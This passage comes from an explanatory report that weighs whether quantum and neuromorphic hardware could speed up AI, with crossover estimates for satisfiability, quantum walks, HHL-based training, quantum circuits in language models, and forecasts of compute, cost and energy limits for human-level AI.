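The classical rival is Sparrow, the fastest of the solvers that the team tested, whose running time grows as 2^(0.176*n*). With 623 layers, the quantum algorithm's time grows as about 2^(0.044*n*), which makes the speedup quartic:

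| Speedup | Layers | Variables at the crossover | Physical qubits | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 71 | 242 | 152 million | 3 years |
| Cubic | 253 | 191 | 84 million | 65 hours |
| Quartic | 623 | 179 | 74 million | 15 hours |

These times assume that one physical operation in 1,000 fails and that a round of error checks takes a microsecond. A logical step takes about 28 rounds, or 28 microseconds, so it is slower than Hoefler and colleagues' 10-microsecond gate. The required number of qubits is harder to reach, since ibm_phoenix has 120.

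The 15-hour crossover assumes modest classical hardware. Omanakuttan and colleagues limited Sparrow to 269 watts, the power the quantum computer needs for decoding errors, which is enough to run 46 processor cores. The quantum computer would need much more power for refrigeration and control electronics. Dallaire-Demers cites estimates from 1 milliwatt to about 6 watts per physical qubit, and even the lowest would total 74 kilowatts for 74 million qubits.

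The team also compared the algorithm with Sparrow running on all 725,760 cores of the supercomputer MareNostrum 5. The crossover time rises to 65 hours if Sparrow gains as much from extra cores as it did in the best test on random problems, and to 20.7 days if its speed grows in proportion to the number of cores. These times could fall to 3 hours and 22 hours, respectively, if error rates were ten times lower, logical steps were five times faster, and preparing special states took a fifth of the resources.

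The quartic speedup is an extrapolation, because the evidence for how the algorithm improves with more layers comes from versions with few layers. The trend may not continue to 623 layers. The estimate also leaves out the overhead of moving qubits next to each other.

Random problems may also be unusually favourable to quantum computers. *Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure* (2024) used problems with patterns like those in industry, which good classical solvers can exploit. With a time limit of one day, only Grover's algorithm had any chance of beating the classical solver, and only in a very limited range of cases. That chance also depended on measuring the algorithm by its number of successive layers of T gates, which assumes that gates in the same layer run in parallel.

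### Quantum walks

*Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (Incudini and Mazzola, July 2026) reduced another crossover estimate from about 1,000 years to less than a day. In its task, which comes from physics, each of *n* "spins" points up or down, and every pair interacts with a random strength. The computer must draw sample arrangements of the spins, with low-energy arrangements more likely to be drawn.

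The usual classical method is a random walk that repeatedly proposes a new arrangement and accepts or rejects it according to its energy. Earlier quantum walks used the same proposals and achieved a quadratic speedup. Incudini and Mazzola generate the proposals by simulating a quantum system, so the walk finds good arrangements in fewer steps. Combined with the quadratic speedup, this gives roughly a sixth-degree speedup in the number of steps.

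The researchers assume physical operations take 20 nanoseconds, measuring and resetting a qubit takes 200 nanoseconds, and one operation in 1,000 fails. They call the 20-nanosecond figure optimistic and also calculate results for hardware up to 1,000 times slower. They compare the quantum hardware with a single FPGA, which takes about 0.28 microseconds per proposal at 50 spins.

If the sixth-degree speedup is real, more classical hardware would make little difference, because 1,000 FPGAs would lengthen the crossover time only about fourfold. But Incudini and Mazzola extrapolated from measurements of how the number of steps grows on systems of up to ten spins.

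A different classical method, checking every arrangement, may be a bigger problem for the one-day figure. In a day, the FPGA can make about 3 × 10¹¹ proposals. The number it needs grows about as fast as the number of arrangements, which suggests that the systems at the crossover have fewer than 40 spins. A GPU could calculate the energy of all 10¹² or so arrangements of 40 spins and then sample exactly, which should take well under a day. The quantum walk could still win on larger systems, since Incudini and Mazzola estimate that it could handle about 90 spins in a year, and 90 spins have far too many arrangements to check.

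### Faster classical algorithms for satisfiability

Crossover estimates also depend on how good the classical algorithm is. Earlier studies of 8-SAT compared quantum algorithms with classical ones whose running time grew as 2^(0.42*n*) or 2^(0.345*n*). The 623-layer quantum algorithm would have had nearly an eighth-degree speedup over the second of these, but it has a quartic speedup over Sparrow.

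Until recently, most computer scientists expected such improvements to have a limit. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that the time needed for 3-SAT (the version with three variables per clause) must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time, which applies to any fixed clause length and therefore also to 8-SAT:

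```
2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))
```

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*, since it eventually exceeds *n*^0.99. The algorithms also count all the solutions instead of finding just one.

Omanakuttan and colleagues made their estimate before this result. Their quantum algorithm still takes exponential time, so the new classical algorithms must overtake it on large enough problems. This is an inference from the two formulas, not a published finding. If it is right, the quartic speedup on 8-SAT cannot hold at every problem size, and researchers need to reassess long-range claims of quantum speedups on satisfiability problems.

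The crossover at 179 variables does not change, because the new algorithms are far too slow to use at any realistic size. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. Even after his improvements, a 3-SAT problem with as many clauses as variables would need about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. 3-SAT problems in general would need about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. OpenAI's algorithm would need even larger problems, and both companies state in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

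Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of algorithms built like Anthropic's cannot win on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical version would need a new idea. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) examines whether the new algorithms make quantum computers easier to simulate, and concludes that they probably don't change the prospects for quantum advantage much.

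Before the refutation, Aaronson pointed out in *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)* that Grover's algorithm never had a quadratic advantage over the best classical methods for 3-SAT, because those methods already avoid trying every assignment. He did expect a quadratic speedup on circuit satisfiability, the task of finding an input that makes a given circuit of logic gates output "true". Translating a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate, so the new algorithms don't rule out that speedup when a circuit has many more gates than inputs. But a circuit with more than 68 gates exceeds Hoefler and colleagues' limit for a two-week crossover.

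## Could a quantum computer train or run large neural networks?

An exponential speedup could overcome even a ten-trillion-fold slowdown. Most of a neural network's computation is linear algebra, and in 2009 researchers found a quantum algorithm that solves certain linear-algebra problems in exponentially fewer steps than known classical methods. Many proposals for training or running networks on quantum computers build on this algorithm. The main obstacle is that a quantum computer takes a long time to load or read out the billions of numbers that large networks involve.

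### How HHL solves equations

The algorithm, HHL, takes its name from Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd. It solves equations of the form *Ax = b*, where *A* is a matrix with *n* rows and columns, *b* is a list of *n* known numbers and *x* is the list of *n* unknowns. This system has the solution x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = −0.25:

```
1.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ = 1
0.5·x₁ + 1.5·x₂ = 0
```

HHL has three main steps:

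1. Prepare qubits whose amplitudes are proportional to *b*. Here one qubit is enough, with amplitudes 1 and 0.
2. Split this state into eigenvectors of *A*, the directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and find the stretching factor (eigenvalue) of each. This matrix doubles (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, and *b* is half of one plus half of the other.
3. Divide each part by its eigenvalue. The half of (1, 1) becomes a quarter, the half of (1, −1) stays as it is, and they add up to (0.75, −0.25).

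The qubit's amplitudes are now proportional to the solution, at about 0.95 and −0.32. A measurement gives 0 in 90% of runs and 1 in 10%. After many runs, the user would know that x₁ is three times as large as x₂ in magnitude, but not that they have opposite signs.

A trillion unknowns fit into the amplitudes of 40 qubits. According to Gundlach and colleagues, HHL's running time grows with log *n*, while that of a good classical method grows with *n*. They adopt a list of conditions that Scott Aaronson published in 2015 for keeping this advantage:

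- The computer can prepare the state for *b* quickly.
- The matrix is sparse, with only a few nonzero entries in each row.
- The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, stays small. It is 2 in the example.
- The user needs only a summary of *x*, such as a weighted average, and not all *n* values.

Gundlach and colleagues think deep learning is unlikely to meet these conditions. Google researchers Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) write more generally, in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, that exponential quantum speedups in linear algebra often shrink on practical problems, many of which "do not appear sufficiently quantum shaped".

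### Loading and reading the numbers

Preparing a quantum state from *n* arbitrary numbers generally takes about *n* operations. Since the classical method's time also grows with *n*, loading the data cancels the exponential gain.

Reading out the answer is just as slow, because every measurement requires a new run of the algorithm. Recovering *n* values takes at least on the order of *n*/ε² runs, where ε is the permitted error. For the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 and an error of 1%, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ runs, which would take more than 50 years even at a microsecond each.

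Quantum random access memory (QRAM) is a proposed solution to the loading problem. Ordinary memory returns the number stored at one address, whereas QRAM would accept a superposition of addresses and return the matching superposition of numbers. The leading design, called the bucket brigade, arranges switches in a tree, so a lookup among a trillion numbers passes through only 40 levels.

The tree would still contain about a trillion switches. Gundlach and colleagues explain that correcting errors in all of them would take time proportional to their number, which would remove the benefit. Without error correction, the switches would have to be very reliable. The accuracy that HHL needs may be feasible, but a Grover search makes so many lookups that error rates would have to be many orders of magnitude below today's 0.1% to 1%.

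Better classical algorithms have shrunk some supposed quantum gains. In 2019 the computer scientist Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm for recommendation systems that removed the exponential advantage of a quantum one. Researchers call this dequantization. The quantum algorithm required data already stored in a structure that makes quantum states easy to prepare. An ordinary computer can use a similar structure to pick entries at random, with probabilities proportional to their squares, much as a quantum measurement would. From the list (3, 4), it picks the 3 with probability 9/25 and the 4 with probability 16/25. Such samples are often enough when the data matrix has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few patterns.

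Kerenidis (2026) writes in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* that dequantization usually reduces an exponential gain to a polynomial one. Kerenidis, who is also affiliated with a quantum company, adds that the resulting classical algorithms appear slower in practice than ordinary methods that work on the whole matrix. A quantum computer might therefore still beat the methods people use, but an exponential gain over one classical algorithm no longer shows that it would.

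### Four tasks in deep learning

Gundlach and colleagues surveyed quantum algorithms for many parts of deep learning and asked how large each problem must be before the quantum computer wins. They give a size of 10²⁴ for hyperparameter search, which means trying out settings such as the size of each training adjustment. The other crossover sizes in this table follow from their slowdown factor of 10¹³ and the step counts they list, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors:

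| Task | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Size at the crossover | Size in current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices | *N*³ | *N*² | 10¹³ rows | About 16,000 in Llama 3 405B |
| Attention over *N* tokens | *N*² | *N*^1.5 | 10²⁶ tokens | 4 million in SpikingBrain's speed test |
| Searching *N* hyperparameter settings | *N* | √*N* | 10²⁴ settings | Several hundred |
| Clustering *N* data points | *N* | log *N* | About 4 × 10¹⁴ points | About 10¹³ tokens in a training set |

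Matrix multiplication is the most important operation for neural networks. For matrices with 16,000 rows, the quantum algorithm reduces the number of steps by at most a factor of 16,000, so it would still cost about 600 million times as much as a GPU. Even ignoring prices, the slowdown factor is about 10¹⁰, so the matrices would need about ten billion rows for the algorithm to match a GPU. The algorithm also gives only approximate results, and limiting the error to 1% would make it another 100 times slower.

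The attention figure assumes that each token relates to only one other. If each relates to 100 others, the crossover rises to 10²⁸ tokens. In hyperparameter search, Grover-type algorithms also fail easily if the same settings can give different results on different attempts, as they often do in training.

Clustering, which sorts data into groups of similar items, comes closest to being useful. Developers use it to remove duplicates and choose training examples. Training sets would reach the crossover after five or six more doublings. But the quantum method needs QRAM and data that fall into clear groups. Gundlach and colleagues also report that QRAM errors might limit some algorithms to about 2⁴⁰ (a trillion) items, well below the crossover.

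The survey covers only algorithms with known step counts and assumes no better ones will appear. A new quantum algorithm for matrix multiplication could change the result, though it would still need a way to load the matrices.

### Training as one system of equations

In 2024 Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a quantum method for the entire training process. Under certain conditions, its running time grows only as a power of log *d*, where *d* is the number of weights, while ordinary training takes time proportional to *d*. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and estimates how long it would take.

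HHL solves only linear equations, but in training, the change in each weight can depend on products of weights. The proposal gets around this with Carleman linearization, which treats each product as a separate unknown. Suppose a network has a single weight, *u*, and each training step changes it like this:

```
exact rule:       u(t+1) = 0.9·u(t) + 0.1·u(t)²

with v = u²:      u(t+1) = 0.9·u(t) + 0.1·v(t)
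                  v(t+1) = 0.81·v(t)        (dropping u³ and u⁴)
```

If *u* starts at 0.5, the exact rule gives 0.450 after two steps and the linear version gives 0.448. Keeping more products would reduce the error. The method then combines the equations for all training steps into one large system and solves it. With a million weights, products of up to three weights and 100 steps, the system has about 10²⁰ unknowns, but its solution fits into 67 qubits.

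The conditions are strict. Each weight's change may depend on only a few other terms, and most weights must be zero both before and after training. The errors from dropped products must also fade instead of building up, which requires the network's error to curve upwards in every direction, like the inside of a bowl. Wolf and colleagues consider this condition unnatural for typical networks. Liu's team also has a version for less well-behaved cases, but its running time grows with the square of the number of training steps.

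Wolf and colleagues compared the quantum method with classical ones for 100 training steps, assuming that only 100 weights are nonzero at the end. The costs of ordinary training come from a ResNet image classifier:

| What the quantum side includes | Classical rival | Weights at the crossover | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the solver | Classical solver for the same enlarged system | About 10³ | About 10⁹ seconds |
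| Loading the state and reading out the result | The same solver | About 10⁶ | About 10¹⁹ seconds |
| The full method | Ordinary training | About 10²¹ | Over 10²⁰ seconds |

The first two rows compare against a weak baseline, because ordinary training never has to solve the enlarged system. Reading out 100 weights to an error of 0.01 takes about 100³/0.01² = 10 billion runs, which explains the jump from 10⁹ to 10¹⁹ seconds. The crossover time in the last row is hundreds of times the age of the universe. In their conclusion, Wolf and colleagues put the crossover more cautiously at more than 10²⁰ weights and 10¹⁹ seconds.

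The exponential gain also disappears when the comparison covers all of training. To set up the equations, an ordinary computer has to calculate once how each weight affects the network's error, which takes time proportional to *d*. Ordinary training repeats this calculation at every step, so over 100 steps the quantum method can be at most about 100 times faster. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero at the end, the quantum method is always slower.

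The estimate is too pessimistic in one respect. Wolf and colleagues calculated the resources needed for a slower solver than the one Liu's team has in mind, because only the slower one has a published resource estimate for error-corrected hardware. Its running time grows with the square of the condition number divided by the square of the permitted error. The faster solver's running time grows with the condition number and the logarithm of the required precision. At the estimate's condition number of 202 and permitted error of 0.01, the faster solver would need roughly 400,000 times fewer steps if the constants were equal, which nobody has shown. The crossover would then come at around 10¹⁵ weights and ten million years.

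Other assumptions favour the quantum computer. The estimate assumes that the classical processor performs only 10⁹ FLOP/s, about 300,000 times less than an A100's peak. It also assumes that a quantum gate takes 10 nanoseconds, a thousandth of the time that Hoefler and colleagues assumed. Using an A100 instead would raise the crossover for the faster solver back to nearly 10²¹ weights. The estimate also leaves out failed runs and the preparation of special states for T gates. Spreading the 10 billion readout runs over many quantum computers would shorten the wait, but would take an enormous number of machines.

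### An exponential saving in memory

The best evidence that quantum computers could help with large classical datasets concerns memory rather than speed. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small quantum computer can classify some datasets with exponentially less memory than any classical machine would need to do equally well from the same number of samples. The number of qubits grows as a power of log *D*, where *D* is the number of features of each item, such as the words that may appear in a review. A classical machine whose memory grows only as *D*^0.99 is too small. The paper proves similar results for linear equations and for principal component analysis, which finds the main pattern of variation in a dataset.

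Their method, quantum oracle sketching, needs no QRAM. It builds the effect of a QRAM lookup out of a stream of random samples and never stores the dataset. In the simplest case, the data are *N* items, each labelled 0 or 1, and the goal is to flip the sign of the amplitude of every item labelled 1, as a function call in Grover's algorithm does:

1. Receive a random item and its label.
2. If the label is 1, rotate the phase of that item's amplitude by a small angle, π × *N*/*M*, where *M* is the total number of samples.
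3. Discard the sample and repeat.

Each item appears about *M*/*N* times, so the rotations for an item labelled 1 add up to about π, which flips the sign. With four items and 4,000 samples, each rotation is π/1,000. If one item happens to appear 1,030 times, its total is 3% too large. More samples would reduce such errors.

An algorithm that makes *Q* lookups needs a fresh sketch for each lookup, and each sketch must be *Q* times more accurate. The number of samples therefore grows as *N* × *Q*², divided by the permitted error. A million items, 100 lookups and an error of 1% would require about a trillion samples, ignoring constants. At 50,000 logical gates per second and only one gate per sample, processing those samples would take about eight months.

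Zhao and colleagues read out the result by measuring the final states in a way that yields a small classical model. An ordinary computer can then use this model to classify new items that have only a few nonzero features and aren't too close to the boundary between the classes.

The proof that classical machines need so much memory requires no unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. It uses datasets that scatter each useful piece of information over many samples, so a machine with too little memory loses the first part before the rest arrives. If the data also change over time while the underlying pattern stays the same, such a machine needs vastly more samples. But these datasets are specially constructed, and ordinary ones may be easier for classical machines.

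Zhao and colleagues simulated the method on a classical computer, using real film reviews and measurements of gene activity in blood cells. They predicted its performance without running the full quantum circuits. The method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Classical methods that store the data needed about a million times as many units of memory, and those that process a stream needed about 10,000 times as many.

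These ratios compare logical qubits with stored numbers. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each and fit easily on a phone. The advantage would be valuable only for datasets too large to store, such as the output of some scientific instruments. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory to hold the data takes a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice. The advantage therefore can't be counted as extra FLOP/s. The proof also covers simple linear models, and nobody has extended it to training a deep network.

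### The case for quantum AI

Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, are much more hopeful. Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum lab and is an author of the oracle sketching paper. The essay relies partly on another algorithm that he helped to develop, for networks with very wide layers. It compares the effort of training with *n* examples and about as many weights, going through the examples *t* times:

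```
ordinary training:   t × n²
quantum training:    n + t × log n
```

With a trillion examples and ten passes, ordinary training takes 10²⁵ steps and quantum training about 10¹². The saving is a factor of about 10¹³, which only matches the slowdown factor that Gundlach and colleagues use. But the first *n* steps load the data into QRAM, and further networks could reuse that data with almost no extra steps, so the total saving could be much larger.

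Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a fault-tolerant QRAM with such fast lookups at a reasonable cost. Gundlach and colleagues add that the algorithm's inventors checked its conditions on MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits, and that it may not work on other data. The algorithm also returns a trained network's answers but not its weights, so nobody could run the trained network on ordinary chips.

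The essay also describes uses that avoid the loading problem. Ordinary neural networks could train on the results of quantum simulations of molecules and materials. A quantum computer could also process states directly from quantum sensors. In a 2022 experiment, Google and its partners showed that this can require exponentially fewer examples than measuring the states first. These uses would help AI in physics and chemistry, but Gundlach and colleagues consider it unclear whether they would help with language or images. Spiropulu and Neven answer "We don't know yet" when asked whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning matter in practice.

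### Quantum circuits inside language models

A quantum circuit with adjustable gates can serve as a layer of a neural network. It processes one input at a time, so it needs no QRAM. However, large generic circuits are difficult to train because a small change to a gate has almost no measurable effect on the output, a problem known as a barren plateau. Circuits simple enough to avoid this problem are often easy to simulate on a classical computer. The trade-off between what a circuit can represent, how easily it trains and how easily a classical computer can simulate it is a central unsolved issue, according to Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Quantum Deep Learning*.

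Kerenidis proposes circuits that should be trainable and hard to simulate. In one version, the best known classical method needs about 10¹⁵ operations to reproduce a single output. The design reduces the computation needed for training, but a 300-qubit circuit would still need about 120,000 different circuit evaluations for each adjustment of its gates. Kerenidis says only tests on real data can show whether such circuits compute anything useful.

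The company Multiverse Computing has put much smaller circuits into existing language models. In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,024 two-qubit circuits into one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and trained the circuits on ordinary hardware. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 1.4%. An unrestricted classical matrix in the same place lowered it by 3.3%, though with about 2,700 times as many adjustable numbers.

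Each two-qubit circuit is equivalent to a 4 × 4 matrix, so together the circuits replace about 16,000 multiplications per token. An ordinary processor can do these in less than a thousandth of a second. IBM's quantum processor took 3 minutes 6 seconds for the first token and about 4 hours 24 minutes for one complete sequence. Larger circuits would be harder to replace with an ordinary processor, but they also fail more often. In a noise simulation with a smaller model, three-qubit circuits increased perplexity 35-fold.

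In a newer experiment, *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026) replaced a larger part of a model. They removed eight of the 48 blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which held 16% of its 30 billion weights, and put one quantum module in their place. The module has 32 eight-qubit circuits and about 145,000 adjustable numbers. Perplexity on a standard text collection rose by only 0.9%.

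Most of this success seems to come from the model's redundancy. Simply deleting blocks from the middle of a language model often does little harm, and a classical module of the same size did slightly better than the quantum one. Amoussou and colleagues also tested whether the quantum part mattered by replacing a single, more important block:

| What replaces the block | Perplexity (lower is better) |
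|---|---|
| The original block | 8.67 |
| Nothing | 11.94 |
| Trained quantum circuits | 9.23 |
| Quantum circuits with random, untrained settings | 9.08 |
| Quantum circuits without entanglement | 8.99 |
| A classical module of the same size | About 9.0 |

The trained, entangled circuits did slightly worse than circuits with random settings or no entanglement. Most of these results come from a single training run, so the small differences may be chance. Still, there is no sign that the module benefits from anything specifically quantum, and Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage. They calculated the perplexities by simulating the circuits on ordinary hardware, because running them on IBM's processor takes three jobs per token, at about a minute and a half each.

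## Would either kind of hardware bring human-level AI sooner?

New hardware can bring human-level AI sooner only if a shortage of suitable computing is delaying it. Early forecasters mostly considered when a computer would be fast enough to run a mind. Later forecasters have focused more on when a developer could afford to train one, which takes far more computing.

### From running a brain to training one

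The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on an estimate of a billion instructions per second for the retina. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he argued that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do, and predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s.

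In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power around 2020 and a machine to pass for a human in conversation by 2029, about nine years later.

Moravec's hardware date was about right. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, although an instruction and a floating-point operation aren't quite the same unit. But we can't infer from that date when the software will be ready.

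Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the economy profoundly. She estimated the computing required from biological comparisons, such as the amount a brain does in a lifetime, and compared it with what a developer could afford:

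```
affordable training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms
```

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gave a 46% chance that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2050. Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

New kinds of hardware would affect this model by changing FLOP per dollar. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra assumed the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a million-fold fall by 2100. It also summarises her case that better chip designs and cheaper manufacturing could provide a 144-fold gain in about 20 years. The remaining factor of about 7,000 would have to come in later decades. For the long term, Cotra listed optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing, quantum computing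 and technologies nobody has thought of yet. Hadshar's version of the list doesn't include neuromorphic chips. Cotra considered her hardware forecast the least robust part of the model, especially after 2040.

Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, were more pessimistic in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where they expected prices to halve only every 4.1 years. Hadshar attributes most of the long-run difference to doubts about new technologies such as optical computing. Over 25 years, computing would become about 70 times cheaper at the superforecasters' rate, compared with about 1,000 times at Cotra's. Using the superforecasters' figures in Cotra's model moves the median date from 2050 to about 2090, but slower growth in spending accounts for more of that change than chip prices do.

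By 2023, ordinary chips already offered more FLOP per dollar than Cotra had predicted for 2025 or the superforecasters had predicted for 2024.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating progress in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that better algorithms have made training about 3 times more efficient each year, while she expected about 1.3 times. Effective training compute, which combines the amount of computing with these efficiency gains, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, without requiring a new kind of hardware. When John Crox put the newer figures into a related model by Tom Davidson, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

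### What ordinary chips can already do

Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022, can perform up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with as much computing power as 2 million H100s, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

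Existing hardware could also meet higher estimates of the compute needed to match the brain. Carlsmith's upper figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s equals the combined peak of 50 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that an Anthropic and Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Its peak would be about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second, more than the 10²¹ that Carlsmith thinks probably isn't needed.

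These are peak rates, and hardware that reaches them may still lack enough memory or the right software. But if Carlsmith's range is roughly right, developers already have hardware that can do enough arithmetic to run a human-level AI. New hardware would have to help with something else, such as memory, energy use, training costs or the supply of chips.

Training a large AI model uses far more computing than a brain does while learning. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 language model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times as much. More computing would therefore be most useful for training, but neither neuromorphic nor quantum hardware can yet train a large network. For now, neuromorphic chips could at most do the parts of training that involve only running the model.

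### What a tenfold gain is worth

Suppose that a new kind of chip made all AI computing ten times cheaper. One way to judge this gain is to work out how long existing trends would take to provide it. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, it takes log 10 / log *g* years to grow tenfold. The table uses growth rates based on Epoch AI's data:

| Trend | Change per year | Time for a tenfold change |
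|---|---|---|
| AI computing power sold each quarter | 2.5-fold growth | 2.5 years |
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5-fold growth | 1.4 years |
| Effective training compute, including better algorithms | 10.7-fold growth | 1 year |
| Cost of reaching a given benchmark score | 13-fold fall | 11 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3-fold growth | 8 years |

The first row measures new supply, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but its growth rate would approach 2.5-fold a year if new supply kept growing at that rate for several years.

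This comparison leaves out cost. Much of the growth comes from companies buying more chips, so matching a tenfold gain this way is very expensive, while better hardware would save money. The comparison also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. The Dwarkesh Podcast website breaks down a threefold annual increase into factors of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from AI taking over production capacity that other devices use. The last source will start to run out by the end of 2027. Without it, growth would fall to about 1.7-fold a year, and a tenfold gain would be worth more than four years of growth.

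Counts of operations can also understate progress. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, the capacity to run agents increases tenfold in about a year and a half.

The 13-fold fall in cost is from another Epoch AI analysis, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). It reflects cheaper chips, better algorithms and smaller models, but it measures the cost of matching an old result. The cost of reaching an ability that no AI has had before may not fall at the same rate. The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold on two sets of mathematics problems. A tenfold gain would equal two years of progress at the first rate and less than nine months at the second.

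Effective training compute is the most relevant measure for estimating when human-level AI will arrive. Hardware that increased it tenfold for all training would probably bring the date forward by about a year, if compute is the main obstacle and the hardware is available immediately.

A chip that helped with only part of the work would make less difference. If running a model accounted for half the cost of training, making that half ten times cheaper would reduce the total only 1.8-fold, which is worth about three months. Measured energy savings on neuromorphic chips have often been well below tenfold, and an energy saving reduces the total cost by much less.

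A tenfold gain would still be enormous by the chip industry's standards. Performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a company with such a chip would be about eight years ahead of its rivals.

### Could energy become the limit?

Neuromorphic hardware would matter more if AI developers ran out of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, their electricity demand would grow about 1.8-fold a year and reach roughly 550 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than the United States uses on average today. Chips that did the same computing with a tenth of the energy would need about 55 gigawatts.

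Individual machines are growing too. If the trends described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about eight times as much as the New Carlisle data centre.

Chip designers have also used up one of their easier ways to save energy. They have cut the numbers in AI calculations from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little room to go further. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, performs only about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020.

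Physics allows much larger improvements. A chip that draws 1,000 watts at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second uses half a picojoule per operation. Carlsmith's limit for current multiplier circuit designs is about two millionths of a picojoule. Neuromorphic designers could try to close some of that gap, but so could designers of ordinary chips.

Byrnes considers energy unimportant because it would be a small part of an AI worker's cost. A computer that needed 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 per hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Byrnes points out that this is much less than his local minimum wage.

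Prices for existing chips support his view. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1,000-watt chip uses about 8 cents of electricity per hour, while an H100 rents for $2 to $4. If matching a brain took 50 H100s, the electricity would cost about $4 per hour and the rent $100 to $200, so the cost of chips would be a much bigger problem than the cost of power.

A whole data centre has similar proportions. Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt site that costs $8.5 billion per year, including the cost of the building and equipment spread over their lifetimes. It runs at 71% of capacity, uses 14% extra power for cooling and other overhead, and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

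```
1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834  =  about $590 million per year
```

Electricity therefore accounts for about 7% of the total. Chips that used a tenth of the energy, at the same price and speed, would save about 6%, plus some of the cost of cooling and power equipment.

But even when power is cheap, a company may have to wait years for the power plants and grid connections to supply another gigawatt. Chips that did the same work with a tenth of the power would let it do ten times as much computing at an existing site, if it could get enough of them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes 60% of the annual cost to servers, or about $5 billion per gigawatt, so filling a one-gigawatt site with ten times as many would cost about $50 billion per year. Efficient hardware would therefore speed up AI in this way only if companies had enough money and chips but not enough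 power.

### Memory and chip supply

Memory may be a tighter limit than power. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make almost all of it. Epoch AI describes this memory as perhaps the most binding constraint on chip production in late 2025. It found that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply that year, and over 90% of the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors.

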